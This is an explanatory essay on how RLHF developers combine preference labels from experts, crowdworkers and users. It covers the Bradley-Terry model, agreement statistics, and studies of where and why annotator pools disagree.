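# Combining preference labels from annotators with very different levels of expertise

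## Preference labels and the people who give them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Each judgement is called a preference label. It records which of two responses to the same prompt one annotator judged better, sometimes with the strength of the preference or a tie. Developers use RLHF where software cannot check the answer. A program can test whether code runs or a calculation is right, but not whether a story is engaging, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). People can also often pick the better of two answers without being able to write either, an advantage that Lambert stresses in the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

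The people who give preference labels vary widely in how much they know about the subject they are judging. A crowdworker is a paid annotator who is not required to know the subject of the task. An expert is an annotator chosen for that knowledge. Ordinary users also give labels, for instance when they choose between two chatbot answers shown side by side. Developers who combine all these labels in one training set have to decide how much weight to give each person's judgement.

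### From a prompt to a trained model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the procedure that became standard. They applied it to the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts, so that it responded to instructions in roughly the right manner. Human comparisons came after that.

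The process starts with a prompt. Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back, and the model writes two responses. Response A correctly warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, but hedges by adding that the danger depends on the dose and the person's other conditions, and advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first. Response B confidently and wrongly states that an ordinary dose of ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. An annotator reads both and records which is better.

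Developers then train a reward model on many thousands of such labels. A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and response. Training adjusts the model until the responses annotators chose tend to score higher than those they rejected.

In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to more prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training also includes a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

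Annotators take no part in the last step of training, when the reward model scores the responses. In the InstructGPT project, they ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model learned from these rankings and then scored responses to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. It can therefore learn a mistake that recurs in the labels and apply it to responses nobody has read.

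The labels had a large effect on InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The model also picked up less welcome habits, such as sometimes offering several possible answers to a simple question that had one clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows.

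### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If response A has a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that an annotator will choose A about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

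Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the recorded label. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B, so the less expected label changes the scores more. When several people label one comparison, the loss on that comparison is lowest when the predicted probability that A wins equals the share of labels for A. If one annotator chooses A and three choose B, the best fit to that comparison alone gives A a 25% chance of winning and puts B's score about 1.1 above A's.

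Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains a language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. It calculates a response's reward from the language model's own probabilities, and the reward is higher the more the response's probability has risen relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. DPO then puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula to get the training loss.

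Neither version has a term for the person who gave the label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that this assumes all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism, so the same probabilities hold whoever is choosing. It adds that in practice annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated rewards. Some models add a reliability parameter for each annotator, and some training losses weight labels unequally, but the standard formula does neither.

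Researchers often build datasets as if annotators were noisy instruments that all measure one quantity. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) describes this as the field's implicit view and identifies two well-known datasets on which nobody can check it. HelpSteer2 contains combined scores with no record of who gave them, and each PRISM conversation has a single participant, so no two people judge the same item. The InstructGPT data had a similar gap because the project saved money by collecting only one contractor's label for most comparisons. Where Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement, two of their trained annotators made the same choice about 73% of the time, so on roughly a quarter of comparisons the label depended on who received the item.

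Some of that disagreement is error, and some reflects differences in what people want. Lambert notes that a reward model has to compress honesty, tone, length and much else into one number. One annotator may pick response B because they wrongly believe that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, while another may doubt this but give the same label because they prefer a direct answer to a string of conditions. Wang and colleagues asked their annotators to justify every choice in 10 to 50 words, which preserves some of the difference, but the Bradley-Terry loss does not use these justifications.

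### What makes an annotator an expert

Researchers often don't say clearly what they mean by "expert". Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine-learning papers that refer to experts or non-experts and found that 51 gave no explicit definition. The rest relied mostly on education or certification, profession, or work experience. None of the review's categories is a measured score on the task. This matters because an annotator can have a credential, tested skill on the task, or training in the project's guidelines without having the other two.

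A credential is the easiest evidence of expertise to ask for. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia's open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for scientific questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for non-English tasks.

It is less certain whether credentials predict tested skill. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops with 123 professionals from medicine, epidemiology, ecology and related fields. Participants rated how well they expected one another to perform, then estimated the answers to between five and ten factual questions from their own area. The ratings correlated with years of experience (0.49 to 0.84) but barely with accuracy. Before discussion, correlations between peer rating and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22,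 and none was statistically significant. A negative correlation here means that better-regarded people came closer to the truth.

The groups had only 13 to 25 members, so the analysis could have missed a modest real link. The workshops also compared professionals with one another, and Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally beat lay people on facts within their field. Their result is a reason to be wary of choosing between two pharmacists by their CVs, but it is much weaker evidence about choosing between a pharmacist and a crowdworker.

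Skill can also be narrower than a job title suggests. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, a review of how doctors read medical images, warns that a specialist whom colleagues respect for broad knowledge is not necessarily better at seeing what is in a scan, and that skill in one branch of radiology may not carry over to another. Judging two chatbot answers is likewise a different task from dispensing medicines, though experience dispensing medicines surely helps.

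Training in the guidelines teaches annotators what "better" means in a particular project, for example whether a correct answer with many caveats should beat a shorter one. Ouyang and colleagues chose their roughly 40 contractors partly by testing how well they recognised harmful or sensitive material. They then trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring annotator agreement, notes that novices' labels vary more at first and become more consistent with feedback and curated examples.

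Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong. A crowdworker who has learned to reward caution might well choose response A without knowing anything about warfarin, and might just as readily choose a cautious answer that is false. Subject experts with similar backgrounds can also agree closely while sharing the same bias.

Published papers seldom report how much of this training took place. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from computational linguistics papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks but their training for only 18.7%. They released the guidelines for 34.1%. Annotators may have received training that a paper doesn't mention, so readers can't separate what annotators already knew from what the project taught them.

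Some projects require annotators to have relevant credentials, pass an examination and complete a trial task. *Xpertbench* (2026), which presents a set of professional-level tasks for testing language models, recruited university researchers and experienced practitioners. Each recruit sat an examination in the subject and then did a trial task under the project's real instructions. A senior annotator reviewed the trial and sent back or rejected work that fell short.

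### Weighting, aggregation and routing

A developer who knows something about the annotators can use that knowledge before collecting labels to decide which annotator or pool labels which comparison. This is called routing, and a pool is a group of annotators recruited by the same rule. Ouyang and colleagues routed crudely by telling annotators to skip items that called for expertise they lacked. Liu and colleagues describe a formal version, which searches jointly for the comparison and annotator whose label should add the most information about the reward.

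Aggregation turns several labels on one comparison into one label or one probability. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per comparison on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second response much better). They kept the three labels closest to one another and discarded the comparison if those three were more than two points apart. Otherwise, they averaged the three labels and rounded the result.

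This rule filters out careless labels, but in a mixed pool it could also filter out a lone expert's label. Suppose three crowdworkers lean towards response B, with labels of 1, 1 and 2, while a pharmacist marks response A as much better, with −3. The rule would drop the pharmacist's label and record a slight preference for B. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk for their scientific questions by requiring everyone who labelled them to have a relevant degree.

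Developers can give some labels more weight than others, either when combining votes or later, in the training loss. Their reason may be something other than accuracy. For example, Ouyang and colleagues suggest that members of a minority group might deserve more weight on text that disproportionately affects that group. A factual test of the annotators would not settle whose preference matters in that case.

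The warfarin question has a correct answer, which makes it a simpler case. Suppose one pharmacist and three crowdworkers label it. On similar comparisons, the pharmacist picks the correct response 90% of the time and each crowdworker 70%. These figures are invented, and they reflect tested skill, not the pharmacist's licence. The pharmacist chooses response A, and all three crowdworkers choose response B.

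Should the reward model learn from the majority's label, B, or from the most accurate individual's label, A? The percentages are averages over many comparisons, so they don't show whether the crowdworkers tend to make mistakes on the same ones, as they might if a confident tone misleads all three. They also don't show what the pharmacist's time costs, or whether anyone could have known beforehand that this comparison was worth the pharmacist's time.

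## Measuring how far experts and crowdworkers disagree, and why

To measure how far pharmacists and crowdworkers differ, a developer can run a pilot study in which both pools label the same few hundred comparisons before either starts on the full dataset. Each annotator gets the same instructions, works alone and sees the two responses in random order. The developer stores each label with the annotator's ID.

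Each comparison needs at least two annotators from each pool. Experts also disagree with one another, so the developer can't interpret a gap between the pools without knowing how much people disagree within each one. Precision also depends on the number of comparisons. With 300 comparisons, sampling error alone could shift a measured disagreement rate of 10% by about 3.4 percentage points in either direction.

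### Agreement statistics

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two annotators give the same label. It can look high when both annotators favour the same label, since they will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose a pharmacist and a crowdworker label the same 100 comparisons. They both choose A on 55 and both choose B on 15. On the remaining 30 they disagree, 15 times in each direction. Their raw agreement is 70%. Each of them chose A 70 times, so two people labelling at random at those rates would both choose A on 49% of comparisons and both choose B on 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is:

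κ = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Kappa depends on how evenly the labels are split. If each person had chosen A 50 times, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same raw agreement of 70% would give a kappa of 0.40.

Kappa does not show which way people disagree. Suppose the pharmacist chose A and the crowdworker chose B on all 30 disputed comparisons, as might happen if B always had the more confident tone. Kappa would rise to 0.35, even though the crowdworker's labels would now consistently bias a reward model in one direction. Publishing the full table of counts alongside kappa is safer.

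Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = V_responses / (V_responses + V_raters + V_other)

Each V is a variance, a measure of spread. V_responses comes from real differences between the responses, V_raters comes from some raters being stricter than others, and V_other comes from everything else. An ICC of 0.27 means that differences between responses account for 27% of the variance in the ratings.

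This version of the ICC counts differences in strictness as disagreement. If one rater scores every response one point lower than another rater does, the ICC falls, even though both would pick the same winner from every pair. The ICC also falls when all the responses are about equally good, because raters then have little real difference to agree on.

### Changing the annotator pool

MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models, has almost the same design as this pilot. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each comparison on a five-point scale. The dataset's creators assumed that annotators within a group do not vary, and left this for others to check. Jha did so and found that the two experts on a comparison disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time.

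When the two members of a pool disagree, an analyst needs a rule to give the pool a single label. Jha's main analysis avoids this problem by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these comparisons. The pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the comparisons, and in the remaining disagreements one pool chose a winner while the other called a tie.

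The choice of rule changes these figures a great deal:

| What happens when a pool splits | Pools' labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the comparison out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

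The 9.2% and the 2.5% refer to the same comparisons, about 265 in which the two pools chose opposite winners. If every split within a pool counts as a tie, the pools can choose opposite winners only when both are unanimous, so the count stays the same while the total grows from 2,885 to 10,461. The 29.8% is due in large part to its rule, which gives A the win whenever either of a pool's two members chose it.

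Jha regards 9.2% as a lower bound, because comparisons on which both pools are unanimous are probably the easier ones. But some of the 9.2% may be noise, since some pairs of annotators will agree by luck, and even two pairs of experts would sometimes name opposite winners. Measuring how often that happens would take four experts per comparison, so it is worth paying for four on at least part of a pilot.

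A second dataset gives a hint of how large that baseline might be. MT-Bench is a set of test conversations for chatbots, and Jha found votes from both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts for 292 of its items. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups' labels differed 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. The comparison with MultiPref is rough because the tasks and models differ, but these two fairly knowledgeable groups, neither made up of crowdworkers, reversed each other almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

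Most of this disagreement cancels out in averages. Jha ranked the six models in each dataset by average win rate, using one group's labels and then the other's, and got the same order both times. In MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd labels changed a model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and most of the models' win rates were further apart than that.

However, the order might easily have changed. Two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model moved in 28% of the samples. A longer ranking packs more models into the same range of win rates, so smaller shifts can reorder them. Jha estimates that changing the pool would have an 86% chance of moving at least one model in a ranking of ten, and would almost certainly do so in a ranking of twenty. These estimates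 assume that the models are evenly spaced and that their win rates shift independently.

A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so a stable ranking gives little reassurance to a developer training one. Jha expects the disagreement to carry over into reward models but did not train any. Scattered reversals would partly cancel out during training too, but if the crowd consistently favours some feature of a response, the reward model can learn to reward that feature.

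Jha tested three openly available language models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google, as AI judges, which developers use in place of human annotators. Each model judged a sample of MultiPref comparisons, with each pair of responses shown in both orders. When a judge chose the same response in both orders, it agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points for the three models. Across all the comparisons, the gaps were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of them were no longer clearly different from zero.

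Swapping the order of the responses had a larger effect, reversing the judges' choices on 24% to 45% of comparisons. The judge least affected by order also leaned least towards the crowd. Jha has not confirmed why the judges leaned that way. They may have learned crowd preferences from their training data, but Jha had no record of that data to check. A developer who reports that an AI judge "agrees with humans" should specify which group of humans.

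### Translation and literary writing

Machine translation shows more clearly what crowdworkers miss, because professional translators can point to particular mistakes. For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected ten German translations of each of 1,418 English passages and ten English translations of each of 2,000 Chinese passages. Some of the translations were human and some were by machine. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored them on the same scale from 0 to 6, and a separate group of professionals marked each error.

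The professionals gave every human translation a higher average score than every machine translation. For Chinese, the crowdworkers ranked the two human translations second and seventh out of ten. Their averages ranged only from 4.83 to 5.11, though, so they may have barely been able to tell the translations apart, rather than preferred the machine translations. For German, the professionals' ten averages spanned 1.84 points, and the crowdworkers' spanned 0.46.

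Crowdworkers' scores for one of the German translations show a more definite bias. Linguists had reworded this translation as freely as they could while keeping the meaning. Professionals gave it 4.32, well above the 3.95 for the best machine translation, but crowdworkers placed it below two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues take this as support for the view that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. The crowd's results are noisier because each passage had scores from three professionals but only one crowdworker. However, noise alone should not systematically lower the scores of freely worded translations.

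Other work on translation supports the idea that crowdworkers overlook errors. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier study by Castilho and colleagues, in which crowdworkers scored machine translations more generously than professionals did across 11 languages. Castilho and colleagues suggested that people with no knowledge of translation may not notice the subtle differences that make one version more suitable than another.

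Like Jha, Freitag and colleagues found that experts can agree on averages while disagreeing on individual items. The professionals who gave scores and those who marked errors ranked the translation systems almost identically, but the correlation between their results on individual passages was only about 0.5.

Literary judgements are harder to check against a correct answer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI imitations of 50 well-known authors. Writers from leading US creative-writing programmes and three AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. The 28 expert readers were the same writers, though none judged their own work. The 516 general readers had college degrees but no specialist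 training in writing.

When the AI models worked only from instructions and sample passages, the experts chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. These percentages follow from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report, 0.13 for experts and 1.82 for general readers. The ratios look more extreme than the percentages because each is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one.

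The experts agreed moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.41, while the general readers' kappa was only 0.08. The general readers seldom agreed about which particular excerpts were better, but as a group they chose the AI text more than 50% of the time, which suggests that they were not clicking at random.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained one of the models further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, with a separate version for each. The experts now preferred the AI excerpts 58% of the time, and the general readers 70%, so the experts had evidently not been rejecting AI text as such. Part of their earlier dislike was associated with clichés, and that association almost disappeared after the extra training.

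Experts and general readers may want different things from a story. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), an analysis of which textual features predict readers' choices, found that one group, mostly lay readers, prioritized accessible writing and a rich vocabulary. Preferring an easy sentence to a surprising one is not a mistake in the way that overlooking a mistranslation is.

### Error, different standards and unsettled preferences

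An annotator has made an error if learning a fact they had missed would change their label. If they understand the facts and would still keep the label, they are applying a different standard. If they label the same comparison differently on another day for no new reason, they may have no settled preference about it. All three cases can occur in one person's labels.

Experts with similar training can also apply different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists each rated 360 answers that four language models had written to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to practise using the scales, the psychiatrists worked independently, rating every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities such as empathy, correctness and potential for harm.

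The ICCs for the eight qualities ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Anything below 0.40 is "poor" under the guidelines that Jafari and colleagues followed. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall ICC from 0.27 to 0.53, which still counts only as "fair".

Raters disagreed especially strongly on some of the most dangerous subjects. The typical deviation between raters was 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the worst categories, but their figures show slightly more disagreement about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations than about either.

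Much of the disagreement ran consistently in one direction. On a scale for how clearly an answer set out the limits of what an AI can do, psychiatrist C gave 92% of the answers a 2. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that psychiatrist A gave a 4.

Interviews after the ratings explained why. C gave a high mark only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while A accepted an answer that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Their general priorities also differed. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and C cared most about whether the answer suited the user's culture and circumstances.

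Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a compromise that matches no psychiatrist's judgement. They also doubt that adjudication would help, whether the experts settle disagreements by discussion or a senior expert decides, because someone would have to give up a defensible approach. That seems right for the psychiatrists' broader priorities. But a developer could add one line to the guidelines to settle the narrower question of whether an answer must contain a reminder, although C might still think the line was wrong.

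These were ratings, not preference labels. A psychiatrist who gives nearly every answer a 2 is strict, but strictness alone does not change which of two answers they prefer. The low ICCs may therefore exaggerate how often the three would have preferred different answers.

The study also had only three raters, all trained at US institutions, which is too few to show how common each approach is among psychiatrists. Each rater scored each answer only once, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement came from raters being inconsistent with themselves.

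That inconsistency can be large. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One annotator in the PRISM dataset scored an identical exchange, a user's hello and the model's polite greeting, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found less absurd examples. Another PRISM annotator gave scores of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another to the same neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The same person could reasonably find that answer balanced one day and evasive the next. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. It contains some information about what they value, whereas the scores for the greeting probably contain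 none.

Wording also affected the ratings in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which US-based annotators scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of requests that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. The exact percentage means little outside this dataset, because there were only three pairs and one researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

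Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of excluding less consistent annotators from the vote. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's scores. They split the annotators at the median on this measure and repeatedly drew five people to vote on whether each request was harmful.

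The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. In their appendix, they count 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but they don't explain how these counts produce the 18.6%.

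The test shows that removing annotators can change the result, but not that it makes the result better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The test's measure of consistency is also questionable, because requests within one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who separates mild cases from severe ones may look inconsistent, while one who rates everything in the theme as severe looks consistent. This could partly explain why consistency is linked to harsher scores.

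*PluriHarms* reports that models tailored to individual annotators predicted their ratings better than models of the consensus did, so some of the disagreement in this dataset must come from differences between people that are stable enough to learn. A developer who removes half the annotators could lose information about those differences along with the noise.

### What the annotators are for

If two pools of annotators apply different standards, someone has to decide which standard the model should learn. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the choice depends on the role the developer wants annotators to play, and that developers rarely state that role.

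In what Coyne calls the extension model, annotators label each comparison as the developer would with time to look at them all. The InstructGPT researchers largely worked this way and said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In the evidence model, annotators tell the developer something the developer doesn't already know, such as a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority model, a representative group decides how the system should behave, and the developer follows the decision because of whom the group's members represent, not because they are likely to be correct.

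The case for relying on experts is strongest when labels are evidence about facts. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine, and the warfarin question is similar. For such questions, the developer should choose annotators for their knowledge and may exclude people who lack it.

Expertise matters much less when the labels are meant to show what a community thinks. To learn whether the public finds a phrase offensive, a developer needs a representative sample, or perhaps someone unusually good at judging public opinion. A linguist's label shouldn't get extra weight just because linguists know more about language.

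Under the authority model, an expert's vote counts the same as anyone else's. Coyne suggests this model for politically controversial matters, such as whether a chatbot should answer a contested question. Experts could still inform the group before it votes, as expert witnesses inform a jury.

The extension model gives experts more say only if they are better at predicting what the developer wants. For judging a chatbot's tone, an annotator who knows the company's style guide well may be more useful than a professor. But if the developer wants true answers, Coyne points out that annotators should be good at finding the truth, and experts regain their advantage.

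How to interpret a kappa also depends on the annotators' role. Low agreement is a warning sign when they are supposed to track facts or the developer's wishes. When they represent a population whose members differ, low agreement may accurately reflect those differences, and removing people who disagree with the majority would defeat the purpose. The general readers' kappa of 0.08 in the fiction study would be alarming in a test of drug knowledge, but a company that wants to know what the public likes to read can treat it as evidence that tastes differ.

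A single comparison can involve several of these roles. In the warfarin example, response A is more accurate and response B is more direct. Coyne recommends asking about each quality separately and choosing annotators to suit it, so that pharmacists judge whether an answer is safe and other people judge whether it is clear. Coyne accepts that the developer must still decide how much clarity should count against accuracy when they conflict. For medical advice, few people would let clarity outweigh a dangerous mistake.

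The psychiatrists' dispute about reminders does not fit neatly into any of the roles. Whether a reminder makes people safer is a factual question that research could answer, and psychiatrists are well placed to interpret the results. How much inconvenience or coldness users should accept for that safety is partly a question of values, on which patients may have as much right to be heard as psychiatrists.

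### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The developer can collect evidence about all these causes in a pilot, for a modest extra cost. The developer first repeats some items to see how often annotators agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, and at least 15 to 20 per person, with 20 or more other items between an item and its repeat. The repeat should preferably come in a later session. In a pilot of 300 comparisons, 18 repeats would be enough. Swapping the order of the responses in a separate set of repeats will catch annotators who favour whichever response comes first.

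The results give a baseline for the rest of the pilot. Two people who have the same views and are equally consistent will agree about as often as each agrees with their own earlier labels. Suppose annotators agree with the other pool 74% of the time. If they repeat their own labels 75% of the time, their inconsistency explains nearly all of the disagreement. If they repeat their own labels 95% of the time, the pools probably differ in knowledge or standards.

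To see whether the disagreements lean one way, the developer next takes the comparisons on which the pools chose opposite winners and counts how often the crowd chose the longer response, the more confident one, or the one that agreed with the user. A roughly even split suggests scattered mistakes, which more votes will tend to remove. If the split is lopsided, that suggests the crowdworkers share an error or a standard, and hiring more people from the same pool won't remove it.

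The developer has to ask annotators for their reasons to tell whether a disagreement comes from error or from a different standard. A sentence or two with each disputed label is often enough, and longer interviews with a few people from each pool can help interpret those reasons. Reasons can also reveal misunderstandings that repeated items miss. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will label repeated items consistently while disagreeing with each other. Clearer guidelines may remove that disagreement without any change to the pool.

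People sometimes invent reasons after they have chosen, so it helps to test an explanation where possible by showing the annotator the relevant fact and asking for the label again. If a crowdworker learns that response B is dangerous and still prefers it because it is easier to read, they are applying a standard that a developer of medical software would have good reason to reject. If all three crowdworkers switch to response A after reading about the risk of bleeding, they had all made the same error, and more votes from people with the same gap in their knowledge would only have made the wrong label look more certain.

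## Recruiting and checking annotators: what laboratories report

A developer can prevent some labelling errors by choosing annotators carefully, and catch others by checking their work. Some developers describe how they do this in much more detail than others. Nvidia has published entry requirements, guidelines and agreement figures, while much of what outsiders know about xAI's annotators comes from news reports.

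### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic selected annotators in almost opposite ways. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers ranked a set of responses and checked how often each applicant agreed with their rankings. They used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff, according to Coyne, who compares the two companies' methods. They also graded applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts.

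OpenAI later measured 73% agreement between its trained annotators, but it had chosen them partly because they agreed with its researchers, so an unscreened pool would probably have agreed less often. OpenAI also could not tell from the screening test whether applicants who disagreed with its researchers had made mistakes or had different standards. That mattered little to OpenAI, which wanted labels that reflected its researchers' own preferences.

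Anthropic's researchers, who were training an assistant to be helpful and harmless, wrote that they "did not filter workers based on agreement". They chose crowdworkers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and banned a few who did very poor work. They mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be as cost-effective as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one.

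That is a reasonable bet if the crowdworkers make different errors, but not if many of them trust a confident tone. OpenAI's test might have missed that habit too, because researchers who don't know about warfarin can't tell which applicants do.

Coyne finds inconsistencies in both approaches. OpenAI screened applicants for agreement with its researchers, but it also asked them how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests that it wanted knowledge its researchers lacked. Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with crowdworkers on Slack, which mixed their own views into judgements they had left to the crowd. Coyne accepts that this may have been necessary in practice.

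In its instructions, OpenAI asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not specify whose idea of harm to apply. An annotator could have used the company's policy, public opinion or their own conscience. Coyne suggests that vague instructions like these may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

### Nvidia's specialist pools

Nvidia gives much more detail about HelpSteer3-Preference. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on its 40,476 comparisons. Scale AI recruited and managed the annotators for general questions, science and code, and another contractor, Translated, did the same for languages other than English. Annotators for general questions did not need the degree, software experience or language fluency that Nvidia required of its specialists.

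The pools also differed in where people lived. About 59% of the science annotators lived in the United States, while 25% of the code annotators lived there, 20% in India, and 15% in Egypt. A difference between two pools' labels could therefore come from culture or language as well as expertise.

Wang and colleagues told annotators to prioritize overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity, and to use length only to break ties. Annotators were to judge the overall impact of any mistakes rather than count them. The guidelines give the example of a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that names the right winner but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names the wrong winner but gets both details right.

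Code annotators were also instructed to consider whether a program had enough explanatory comments, and multilingual annotators were instructed to penalise answers in the wrong language. Annotators could check facts with a search engine but could not use a chatbot.

The guidelines also told annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so they would have skipped the warfarin question. Although the science annotators had relevant degrees, a reward model trained on this dataset should therefore learn little directly about medical advice, where an expert's knowledge could matter a great deal.

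### Agreement before and after filtering

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for the dataset. This version of Cohen's kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so −3 against 3 counts far more than −1 against 1. They calculated it after removing outlying labels, comparisons whose three closest labels were more than two points apart, and comparisons that any annotator had marked as having no valid response.

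An earlier Nvidia dataset shows how much filtering can raise the figure. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used the same scale and the same rule about spread, and reported kappa at each stage:

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All the raw labels | 0.489 |
| The three closest labels, without comparisons that had a wide spread | 0.843 |
| The same, without comparisons whose average rounded to a tie | 0.878 |

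The rule about spread removed 10% of the comparisons. HelpSteer3-Preference's 0.890 includes comparisons that average to a tie, so the nearest equivalent in the earlier dataset is 0.843. The 0.890 can't show whether the newer dataset's annotators agreed more often than the earlier dataset's did before filtering.

The rule would produce a high kappa even from random labels. If three annotators chose at random among the six labels, the rule would discard 72% of their comparisons, and the rest would have a weighted kappa of 0.76 or 0.83, depending on whether the step from −1 to 1 counts as one point or two. Nvidia's annotators were clearly not guessing, since the earlier dataset's raw kappa was well above zero.

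With five annotators, the rule about spread never discards a comparison. The scale has no zero, so at least three annotators must favour the same response, and their labels are always within two points of one another. If four annotators give −3, −3, 2 and 3, the rule discards the comparison. If a fifth annotator adds a 2, the rule drops both −3s and records that the second response is better, although two of the five annotators thought it was much worse.

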